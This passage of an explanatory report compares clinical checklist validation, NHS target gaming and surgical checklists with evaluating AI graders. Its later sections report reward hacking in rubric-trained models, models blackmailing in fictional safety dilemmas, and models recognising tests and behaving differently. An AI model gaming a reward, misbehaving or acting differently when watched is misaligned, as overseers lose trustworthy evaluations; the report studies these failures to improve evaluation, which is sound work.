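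Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, replacing the regression with a set of decision trees that each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it. They compared the health systems at whatever score gave a sensitivity of 60%.

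| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c-statistic | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first at every site. Michigan's c-statistic was just below Epic's reported range of 0.83 to 0.86, and the others were within or above it. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the c-statistics were still 0.80 to 0.90. These results lend some support to Epic's point about tuning, although the company also changed the model in other ways, and nobody tested an untuned copy.

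A shared threshold would still have failed, because Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of cases using Emory's score of 37. The table leaves out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model's scores are unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would reduce its sensitivity from 60% to 42%. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

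### Net benefit

A sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 13% may be good enough for a hospital with plenty of nurses and too poor for one without. Net benefit takes such differences into account by weighing false alarms against the cases found:

**net benefit = (true alarms ÷ cases) − (false alarms ÷ cases) × threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)**

The threshold is the lowest risk at which acting is worthwhile. For the transcript judge, a review threshold of 5% means that the developer would have a person read 20 transcripts to find one flaw, accepting 19 wasted reviews for each useful one. The harm of a false alarm is therefore 1/19 of the benefit of finding a flaw. At a threshold of 20%, the developer accepts only four wasted reviews for each useful one, and the harm of a false alarm is a quarter of that benefit.

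In 10,000 transcripts with 100 flawed ones, the judge raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. At the 5% threshold, the net benefit is (90 − 495 ÷ 19) ÷ 10,000, or 0.0064, which is equivalent to finding 64 flawed transcripts with no false alarms. At the 20% threshold, the net benefit is (90 − 495 ÷ 4) ÷ 10,000, or −0.0034, so the developer would do better not to use the judge.

| Review threshold | Use the judge | Review everything | Review nothing |
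|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0064 | −0.0421 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.0034 | −0.2375 | 0 |

The judge breaks even at a threshold of 15.4%, which is its positive predictive value (90 out of 585). At thresholds below about 0.1%, reviewing every transcript is better because the harm from missing 10 flaws outweighs the effort saved by reading less. Between those limits, the judge is the best of the three options.

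These limits move when the population changes. If the next model produces half as many flaws and the judge's error rates stay the same, the judge's net benefit falls to zero at a threshold of 8.3%. At a site where its specificity is only 80%, its net benefit is negative even at the 5% threshold, although its Youden's J is still fairly high at 0.70. A developer whose threshold is 20% may be able to get a positive net benefit by making the judge stricter about what it flags. With a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 99%, the net benefit at 20% would be 0.0045.

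Riley and colleagues advise choosing the threshold, or a range of thresholds, with clinicians and patients before the analysis. Their heart-attack model overestimates high risks, but it has a positive net benefit at every threshold below 44%. Its errors mostly affect patients whom doctors would consider high-risk anyway. The breast-cancer model does no better than treating everyone at thresholds below 38%.

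Net benefit treats all flaws as equally serious, so a developer who cares more about deleted files than untidy code needs separate calculations. It also gives credit for every true alarm, even when people already know about the problem. The first Epic model's 12% positive predictive value would give it a positive net benefit at a 10% threshold, even though it rarely helped with patients doctors were slow to treat.

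### Reproducing published studies with an AI grader

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (September 2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues tested a grader in an unusual way, by checking whether its scores would lead to the same conclusions as studies in which physicians had done the grading. They first collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models, and used them to test existing models as judges. On one set of diagnostic cases, the physicians gave an average score of 74% of the maximum. Using the same rubric on the same answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro also averaged 74%, but GPT-5 averaged 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 57%.

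The researchers then trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task and tested the resulting model, PrecepTron, on the remaining cases. On the diagnostic set, the share of its scores close to the physicians' rose from 46% to 61%, compared with 67% among physicians. On difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it rose from 82% to 92%, which matched the rate among physicians.

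PrecepTron reproduced the main findings of all five published studies the researchers tried. One finding was that diagnoses became more accurate between a patient's arrival in the emergency department and admission. This supports using the grader to compare groups, but it is weaker evidence that individual scores are accurate, because individual errors can average out across a group. On the diagnostic cases, 39% of PrecepTron's scores differed from the physicians' by more than a tenth of the scale.

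The experiment mainly shows reproducibility, because the test cases were new to PrecepTron but the tasks and the physicians' standards were the same. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that PrecepTron inherits the original physicians' preferences and can't show whether those physicians were right. They suggest retraining it on scores from specialists or local physicians to see whether a study's conclusions change.

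Buckley and colleagues also used PrecepTron to score a kind of answer the physicians had not graded: diagnoses GPT-5 made from only the opening words of each case. With 50 tokens or fewer, about 40 words, GPT-5 included the correct diagnosis in a list of ten for 42% of the journal cases. Guesses from so little text differ from the answers PrecepTron learned to grade, and Buckley and colleagues describe one of the high-scoring examples as borderline. Having physicians grade a random sample of these answers would be an external validation of PrecepTron for this new use.

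### Reporting the results

Medical researchers follow a guideline called TRIPOD, under which they explain their sample size and report calibration and discrimination with confidence intervals. A report on the transcript judge would also need the exact model version and prompt, the sampling weights, the share of transcripts without a usable verdict, and separate results for each model family. Buckley and colleagues want studies to state how much their conclusions depend on the choice of judge. The developer can measure this by running a second judge on the transcripts people have already labelled, which requires no new human labelling.

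## What happens when outputs are optimised against the checklist

A validation study normally tests a checklist on cases that the checklist did not influence. The Ottawa rules do not change how ankles break, so decades of use have not made fractures harder to detect. Hospital managers, however, change their behaviour when their jobs depend on a target. A language model's outputs also change when it is trained against a checklist, because the training algorithm reinforces whatever raises the score.

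Suppose a medical rubric has an item for telling the user when to seek urgent help. Before training, 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones include this advice. If half of all answers are good, 82% of those that satisfy the item are good. A developer then rewards the model for satisfying the item, so it learns to add a stock sentence about urgent help to almost every answer. Now 99% of good answers and 95% of bad ones satisfy the item, and only 51% of those that satisfy it are good. Youden's J has fallen from 0.70 to 0.04, even though the judge correctly identified whether each answer satisfied the item.

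Other population changes may happen to worsen or improve a checklist's performance, but optimisation pushes outputs towards the checklist's mistakes, because a bad answer that passes earns the same reward as a good one and is often easier to produce. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who formulated it while studying Britain's attempts to control inflation through money-supply targets. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure.

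### Waiting times in English hospitals

From 2001, the British government published an annual rating of zero to three stars for each health service organisation, or trust, in England. The rating combined about 50 targets, a few of which counted most, and managers of badly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined what happened to the targeted figures and to the care those figures were meant to measure.

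The figures improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006), Bevan and Hood report that the number of people waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission fell from 67,000 in March 1998 to 24 in March 2005. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and in March 2003 between 10% and 22% of the patients on their waiting lists had waited more than a year, compared with almost none in England.

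Official data for 2004/05 showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found evidence that a third of the trusts had "corrected" some response times to meet the limit. Eye services in Bristol met their target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients are thought to have lost their sight over two years as a result.

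An NHS trust that reports meeting its targets may be providing good care throughout. It may instead be neglecting whatever nobody measures, meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose, or reporting false data. Bevan and Hood argue that neither the government nor the public could tell which was happening, because nobody systematically audited the data. They recommend independent audits and assessments that managers can't fully predict.

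Even so, much of the improvement was probably real. The share of surveyed patients who reported spending less than four hours in an emergency department also rose, from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% two years later. Spot checks at 55 trusts found reporting errors, but not enough to undermine the national trends. Bevan (2009) concluded in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that they had not. OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* summarises later research by Graham Cookson, which found that the targets shortened waits but worsened other measures of quality, such as readmission rates.

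### When the judge gives credit it should not

Researchers can follow this process much more closely in a language model because they can test the model at every stage of training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and a judge scored each answer against the rubric to set the reward.

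Some runs used GPT-4o mini as the judge and others used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the reference standard. Before training, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, the panel graded the trained model's answers to 300 test questions in each field, but these grades never affected the reward.

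Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know how much of the model's apparent progress was false. They looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge now counted as met but had not counted at the previous check:

**exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject ÷ weight of all new credits**

If the new credits are worth 200 points and every judge on the panel rejects credits worth 130, the rate of false credits is 65%. This measure is conservative, because a credit that even one judge accepts doesn't count as false.

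With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger versions of the trained model, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, gave better answers but exploited GPT-4o mini's mistakes at about the same rate.

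A high rate of false credits does not by itself prove that the model was exploiting the judge. A verdict that has just changed to "met" is more likely to be wrong than one that has stayed the same, so some false credits would appear even if the model had learned nothing. The rate also rises when real improvements run out. The total scores are better evidence, because the scores GPT-4o mini gave kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with GPT-4o mini as judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge finished at 0.316.

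The researchers used language models to sort all 53,447 false credits by cause, and found three kinds of reading error:

- In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the judge gave credit for only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out.
- In 29%, the judge matched too loosely, for example by accepting a related concept or checking only that the answer was on the right topic.

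The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training, but GPT-4o mini gave about seven times as many false credits as the other judge. These are ordinary mistakes for a judge, and training made them more frequent, but the kinds of mistake stayed the same. A developer could therefore look for them before training starts.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had another model delete the content that the criterion required. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. Some of the deletions may have been incomplete, but only a great many incomplete deletions could explain figures this high.

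### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a problem that a better judge does not solve. They compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

The judges without rubrics also scored particular qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became almost three times as long.

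The content of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing the facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. HealthBench's criteria are less lopsided, with corresponding figures of 76% and 23%.

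The instructions for judging without a rubric may have contributed to the reversal. They told the judges to penalise padding and pay special attention to false claims, so the judges applied a standard that the model had not been trained to meet. The judges may also overlook the same things, since all three are language models.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and scored it on two parts of HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria, which check things like whether an emergency referral is clear. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the referral not be buried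 in text.

The effect varied by field. Scores on comparable held-out criteria fell by 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative and other writing. The researchers could not explain the rise.

### Generated rubrics as alarms and as targets

Developers often want to use a rubric written by a language model in place of an expert's. In October 2026, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, tested whether changes that matter on one rubric also matter on the other. They took 105 HealthBench questions with their expert rubrics and had Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each write a rubric for every question. GPT-5.6 Terra answered the questions. It then edited each answer as little as possible so that it would meet, or fail, every criterion in one rubric, and a judge scored the edited answer on the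 other:

**transfer = net number of criteria that change on the other rubric ÷ number that could have changed**

If an answer fails eight expert criteria, and editing it to satisfy a generated rubric leaves it failing six, the transfer is 2 ÷ 8, or 25%.

| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Fail every generated criterion | The answer loses 55–70% of the expert criteria it had met |
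| Fail every expert criterion | The answer loses 40–65% of the generated criteria it had met |
| Meet every generated criterion | The answer gains 11% of the missing expert criteria with Opus 5's rubrics, and no clear amount with the others |
| Meet every expert criterion | The answer clearly gains generated criteria only on Qwen's rubrics |

Changes that lowered an answer's score on either the expert or the generated rubric usually lowered it on the other too, but improvements carried over very little. One likely reason is that a good model's answers already contain the obvious points, which both experts and language models put in their rubrics, while the missing points are more particular to whoever wrote the rubric. Similarity ratings support this explanation, as the generated criteria that answers already met were closer to the expert criteria than the generated criteria they failed.

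Common ways of comparing rubrics did not reveal the difference. They gave all three generators middling marks, with few clear differences between them.

A generated rubric is therefore better suited to detecting problems than to serving as an optimisation target. A developer could run it on every new version of a chatbot and investigate when the score drops, while treating a rise as weak evidence of improvement. This works only if nobody trains the chatbot on that rubric, because a model that has learned to satisfy the generated criteria could keep a high score while its answers got worse.

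Even as alarms for worsening answers, generated rubrics have been tested only roughly, because an answer that fails every criterion has lost most of its useful content and real deterioration is usually subtler. When Skalnes and colleagues changed answers to fail one generated criterion they had previously met, the results on the expert's criteria stayed the same in 47% to 57% of cases. Many alarms triggered by one or two criteria would therefore be false by the expert's standard. The difference between making answers worse and making them better also did not appear when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20 wrote the answers.

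Generated rubrics can still be useful targets. Mahmoud and colleagues used them to train a medical model with GPT-OSS-120B, and the model's score on HealthBench's expert criteria rose from about 0.23 to 0.32. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers were much better to begin with, so it may have had less to gain from the points on which experts and generators agree.

### How much the remedies help

Using a stronger judge had the largest effect in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. Training with GPT-4o mini as the judge lowered the overall quality of medical answers, rated without the rubrics, by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale, while training with GPT-OSS-120B lowered it by 0.95. In science, the stronger judge reduced the loss from 1.65 points to 0.31. But the judge scores every answer at every step of training, so a stronger one can make training much more expensive.

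Leaving out criteria at random takes almost no extra resources. In *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the training software ignores a different random part of each rubric at every step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. It applies the same criteria to all the answers being compared, which keeps the comparison fair. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o mini as the judge, then graded the trained model's answers on separate benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o mini.

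| Training | Best score at any point | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria omitted | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria omitted | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Randomly omitting criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. Stopping the ordinary science run at its best point would have given a score of 67.5%, compared with 57.4% from continuing to train with half the criteria omitted. Finding that point requires a trustworthy check during training, but the check can be occasional, and the researchers ran theirs every 20 steps.

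Randomly omitting criteria works less well when several of them repeat the same requirement. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of omission, all three are omitted only 12.5% of the time. Omitting similar criteria as a block removes the requirement half the time, and it raised scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest of these gains is doubtful, because the average gain over two runs of that comparison was less than 1 point. Two runs with the same settings differed by 3.1 points, so the gain from random omission in medicine could also be due to chance. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers gave slightly worse results than the ordinary rubric.

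Grouping criteria changes how much reward the model gets for meeting each one. Suppose a rubric gives one point for the right decision about urgency, which the model makes 20% of the time, and one point for a reminder to drink fluids. Under a weighted sum, always adding the reminder raises the average reward by 1 point. If the model gets the two points only when it meets both criteria, always adding the reminder raises the average by just 0.4. Once the reminder is in place, learning to make the right decision every time adds 1.6 points, twice as much as under the sum.

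*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared several such rewards on the same medical questions:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Consensus criteria | Conversation-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, with one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
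| Groups rewritten, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone does not explain the loss. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of it. In medicine, a single score for the whole list did as well as the most elaborate method, which suggests that the harm comes from rewarding each criterion separately. In science, however, only the rewritten groups helped much.

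None of these rewards brought the model back to its starting score on the consensus criteria. Training it to imitate example answers to the same kind of question, with no rubric score as a reward, raised that score to 66.3, but the model's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell by 5 points.

Checks that use no rubric can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the training score, but they need validation too. In medicine, two judges given no rubric both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a weighted sum, in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. A developer who had used only one judge there would have reached a confident conclusion, but which conclusion would have depended on the judge. Human ratings of a sample of the pairs could show which judge is more reliable.

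Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. The model writes some answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. That likelihood rises as training teaches the model what the rubric requires. In all four main runs, it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The check can't detect anything missing from the rubric, because the answers it uses are based on the rubric.

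### Safety tests and models that recognise them

Developers face the same problem when they train a model to behave well on a safety test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) used fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas reduced the rate to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also explained its values reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%.

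Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

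Training on a small set of examples in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice improved the test result as much as training on a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times the size. It also produced the best overall result on the audits. The improvement is more convincing because the examples did not resemble the test, so the model could not have learned only how to handle the test's kind of scenario.

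Even a test that developers keep out of training can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers at Anthropic found signs of this in some of their audit runs and warn that a model may act differently as a result. They drew their main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention being tested, but acknowledge that this cannot rule out subtler awareness.

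Signs of evaluation awareness are becoming more common in some of the newest models. Anthropic's judge found that this awareness shaped the model's choices in more transcripts from Mythos 5.2 than from Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, also reports an increase in these signs.

A model that recognises a test may still behave the same way in real use. If it doesn't, collecting more test transcripts only gives a more precise estimate of how it behaves when tested. Developers can check for a difference by auditing a random sample of real sessions, where privacy rules allow it. Some of the evidence of gaming in the English health service likewise came from inspectors who visited the trusts instead of relying on the figures the trusts reported.

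## Whether an accurate checklist improves decisions

An accurate checklist does no good unless someone acts on its results. Doctors may ignore or override a rule, and following it changes little if they were already making the same decisions. Medical researchers therefore ask for an impact study after validation, ideally a randomised trial comparing care with and without the rule.

### Rules against doctors' own judgement

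Before running an impact study, researchers can test at much lower cost whether a rule is better than the doctors it is meant to help. They ask doctors for their decision about each patient, apply the rule to the same patients, and compare both with the reference standard. According to *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules*, some researchers recommend doing this first, because a rule that adds nothing to a doctor's judgement would not need an impact study.

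*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors' judgment, from 31 studies of 13 conditions. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed disease in a similar share of the patients they cleared. The rule missed a smaller share in two comparisons and a larger share in eight. No rule both missed less disease and cleared more patients than the doctors did. The table shows four of the studies.

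| Condition and patients | Who decided | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients cleared | Disease among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle or foot fracture (647) | Doctors | 98% | 66% | 62% | 0.3% |
| | Ottawa rules | 98% | 26% | 24% | 0.6% |
| Pulmonary embolism (8,138) | Doctors | 71% | 69% | 67% | 3.0% |
| | PERC | 96% | 25% | 24% | 1.3% |
| Deep vein clot (1,002) | Doctors who knew the rule's result | 98% | 24% | 21% | 1.4% |
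| | Oudega rule alone | 95% | 57% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Pulmonary embolism (277) | Doctors who knew the score | 89% | 67% | 53% | 5.5% |
| | Geneva score alone | 72% | 64% | 55% | 13.2% |

The doctors were better than PERC at telling who had an embolism, as measured by Youden's J (0.40 against 0.21). But 3.0% of the patients they cleared had one, which is above the risk of about 2% at which Kline and colleagues consider testing worthwhile. The doctors had cleared anyone whose risk they judged to be below 15%, a much laxer standard than PERC's, which requires a "no" to all eight questions. Sanders and colleagues think different thresholds explain most of the trade-offs they found.

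In the last two studies, doctors knew the rule's result and could override it. The Oudega rule for deep vein clots would have cleared half the patients. Doctors cleared only a fifth, but clots were equally common in both cleared groups, so overriding the rule was wasteful. With the Geneva score, the doctors' own judgement more than halved the share of cleared patients who had an embolism. A high override rate therefore doesn't show whether a rule is failing or its users are correcting it.

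Of the 31 studies, 27 had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Doctors often recorded their findings on a structured form, which may have improved their judgement. Researchers often calculated the rule's result afterwards, possibly knowing the diagnosis, which would favour the rule.

### Rules in use

The ankle study suggests that the Ottawa rules would lead to more X-rays than doctors' own judgement, but in a French randomised trial the rules reduced X-rays. The doctors in the ankle study probably knew that every patient would have an X-ray, so they could answer "not needed" without any risk. Doctors who would be responsible for a missed fracture may order an X-ray that they don't think the patient needs, and a rule gives them a reason not to order it.

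*Systematic review of the effects of care provided* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 randomised trials of diagnostic rules, including the French trial. A Canadian trial that used the Ottawa rules as an initial screening step found no effect on how long patients stayed in the emergency department. So the same rule can succeed or fail depending on the stage at which it is used and what the researchers measure.

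Results for other conditions were also mixed. In five trials on sore throats, rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions by 14% (confidence interval 1% to 25%). Three trials found that rules reduced antibiotic use for suspected pneumonia without worse outcomes. Three trials in feverish children found no improvement in the process of care. Most of the 27 trials measured a decision, such as whether to prescribe, and few measured patients' health, but the later PROPER trial of PERC measured both.

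Sanders and colleagues also point out that a rule can help without being more accurate than current practice, for example by speeding up a decision. Failure to outperform doctors on accuracy is therefore a weaker reason to abandon a rule.

### The surgical safety checklist

The best-known test of a checklist in use involved a surgical safety checklist, which is not a prediction tool. Researchers based its 19 items on guidelines for safe surgery that the World Health Organization (WHO) published in 2008. The surgical team goes through the list aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the site of the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, check that any antibiotics were given within the previous hour, and count the needles and sponges.

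This checklist's history shows what can happen when an institution requires busy people to complete a list. It can't show whether accurate predictions improve decisions, because the checklist prompts actions instead of making predictions and so has no sensitivity or specificity. The closest equivalent in AI is a release checklist on which staff confirm that they have run the safety tests. An automated judge that scores every transcript can't skip its list as staff can, but the person assigned to read its alarms can still skip reading them.

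*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Soon afterwards, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months before adoption with three months after at 101 hospitals.

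| | Eight pilot hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Both falls in the pilot hospitals were statistically significant, but neither fall in Ontario was. The pilot's fall in deaths came mainly from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance.

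It is unclear how the checklist produced these improvements. At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who received antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%, which could explain why surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. But at one of the richer hospitals, teams completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, and complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, chance, or the teams' knowledge that researchers were watching might explain that drop.

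### Why Ontario's results were different

Atul Gawande, one of the researchers in the eight-hospital study, objected to the Ontario findings. He suggested that the Ontario study might have included too few operations, included too many simple ones, and measured results too soon, according to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*.

Ontario's study gave a 95% confidence interval for the odds of death that runs from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. The study was large enough to rule out anything close to the halving seen in the pilot, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit, so the first objection is partly right. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% would require about 290,000 patients in each period, nearly three times as many as the study had.

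The other two objections are weaker. Deaths among inpatients fell by only 8% (from 1.71% to 1.58%), much the same as overall, so the large share of Ontario patients who went home the same day (about 61%), few of whom die, probably didn't hide a bigger effect. As for timing, Urbach and colleagues began counting three months after adoption and got similar results with longer periods, whereas Haynes and colleagues began counting in the first week.

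The pilot's design may have exaggerated the effect. It had no control group, because its researchers expected staff to carry the new habits from one operating room to another. People also tend to work more carefully when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Complications fell whether or not a data collector was in the room, but the teams could still have known about the study. Selective publication may also have exaggerated the benefit reported in the wider literature. In Ontario, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist and three had significantly more. A hospital from the first group would have found it easier to publish its results.

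Another explanation is that many Ontario teams didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it for at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but nobody checked these figures independently. Patient Safety Solutions' *What’s New in the Patient Safety World* describes an American hospital where reported compliance was 97.6%, but audio recordings showed that teams carried out the checklist accurately only 73.6% of the time. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the list. Lucian Leape wrote in an editorial on the Ontario study that where a checklist is compulsory, "the person responsible for documentation will ensure that all boxes are ticked" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*).

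Compliance would have to have been very poor to explain Ontario's result. If proper use cuts deaths by 47%, as in the pilot, and careless use does nothing, then Ontario's reduction of at most about 20% implies that teams used the checklist properly in fewer than 43% of operations. Compliance that low is possible, since teams at a Dutch hospital cited by Urbach and colleagues fully completed a compulsory checklist for only 39% of operations.

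The Dutch data also show why comparing users with non-users is risky. Compared with patients treated before the checklist was introduced, those whose teams completed it had less than half the odds of dying, while those whose teams didn't use it had 57% higher odds. Not using the checklist is unlikely to have raised the odds that much, so the teams had probably skipped it for sicker patients, such as those who needed emergency surgery.

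Researchers from both studies debated the evidence in 2019, in Urbach, Dimick and colleagues' *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* Urbach and Dimick note that the only published randomised trial, in two hospitals, found fewer complications but no significant fall in deaths. That trial also excluded patients in the checklist group whose teams had not complied, which makes the comparison unreliable, as in the Dutch study. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme with coaching and team training had 22% fewer deaths, but deaths across the state did not fall. The hospitals that finished may have been those most able to improve.

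Haynes and Gawande largely accept this point about South Carolina, but they argue that motivated teams still need a tool. Their best evidence is from Scotland, where a national programme gave hospitals a lot of support and surgical deaths fell by more than a third. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* adds that the death rate had barely changed before the programme and that patients who didn't have surgery saw no such improvement. A general improvement in Scottish hospitals is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the programme included other safety measures, so how much the checklist itself contributed is unknown.

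The checklist alone now seems unlikely to halve deaths, though a well-supported programme may plausibly bring a smaller benefit. Support can improve adherence. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years, partly by adapting the checklist with its staff and standardising how teams should carry it out.

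### Accurate answers that did not help users

AI has a similar gap between how well a system scores and how much it helps. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, reanalysed a randomised trial in which participants used language models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. The models identified 95% of conditions when they received a complete description in one prompt. Participants who used the models identified 34%, no better than participants who had no model. The researchers divided the loss into steps:

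| What the researchers measured | Conditions identified | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor's description, in one prompt | 95% | |
| Model's answer to a patient's description, in one prompt | 83% | 12 |
| Model's answer after a conversation with a patient | 64% | 19 |
| Participant's own final answer | 34% | 30 |

They call the first 31 points the task gap, because a benchmark with realistic conversations could reproduce it. The last 30 points are the outcome gap, which depends on what people do with the model's answers, so only a study of people can measure it. A better rubric might reward a model for asking about missing symptoms, but it couldn't show whether users would take the advice.

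The nearly equal split applies to one question in one trial. The outcome gap was calculated by subtraction, so it also includes the effect of any other difference between the benchmark and the trial. When participants had to choose the right kind of care, such as self-care or hospital, accuracy fell only from 56% to 44%.

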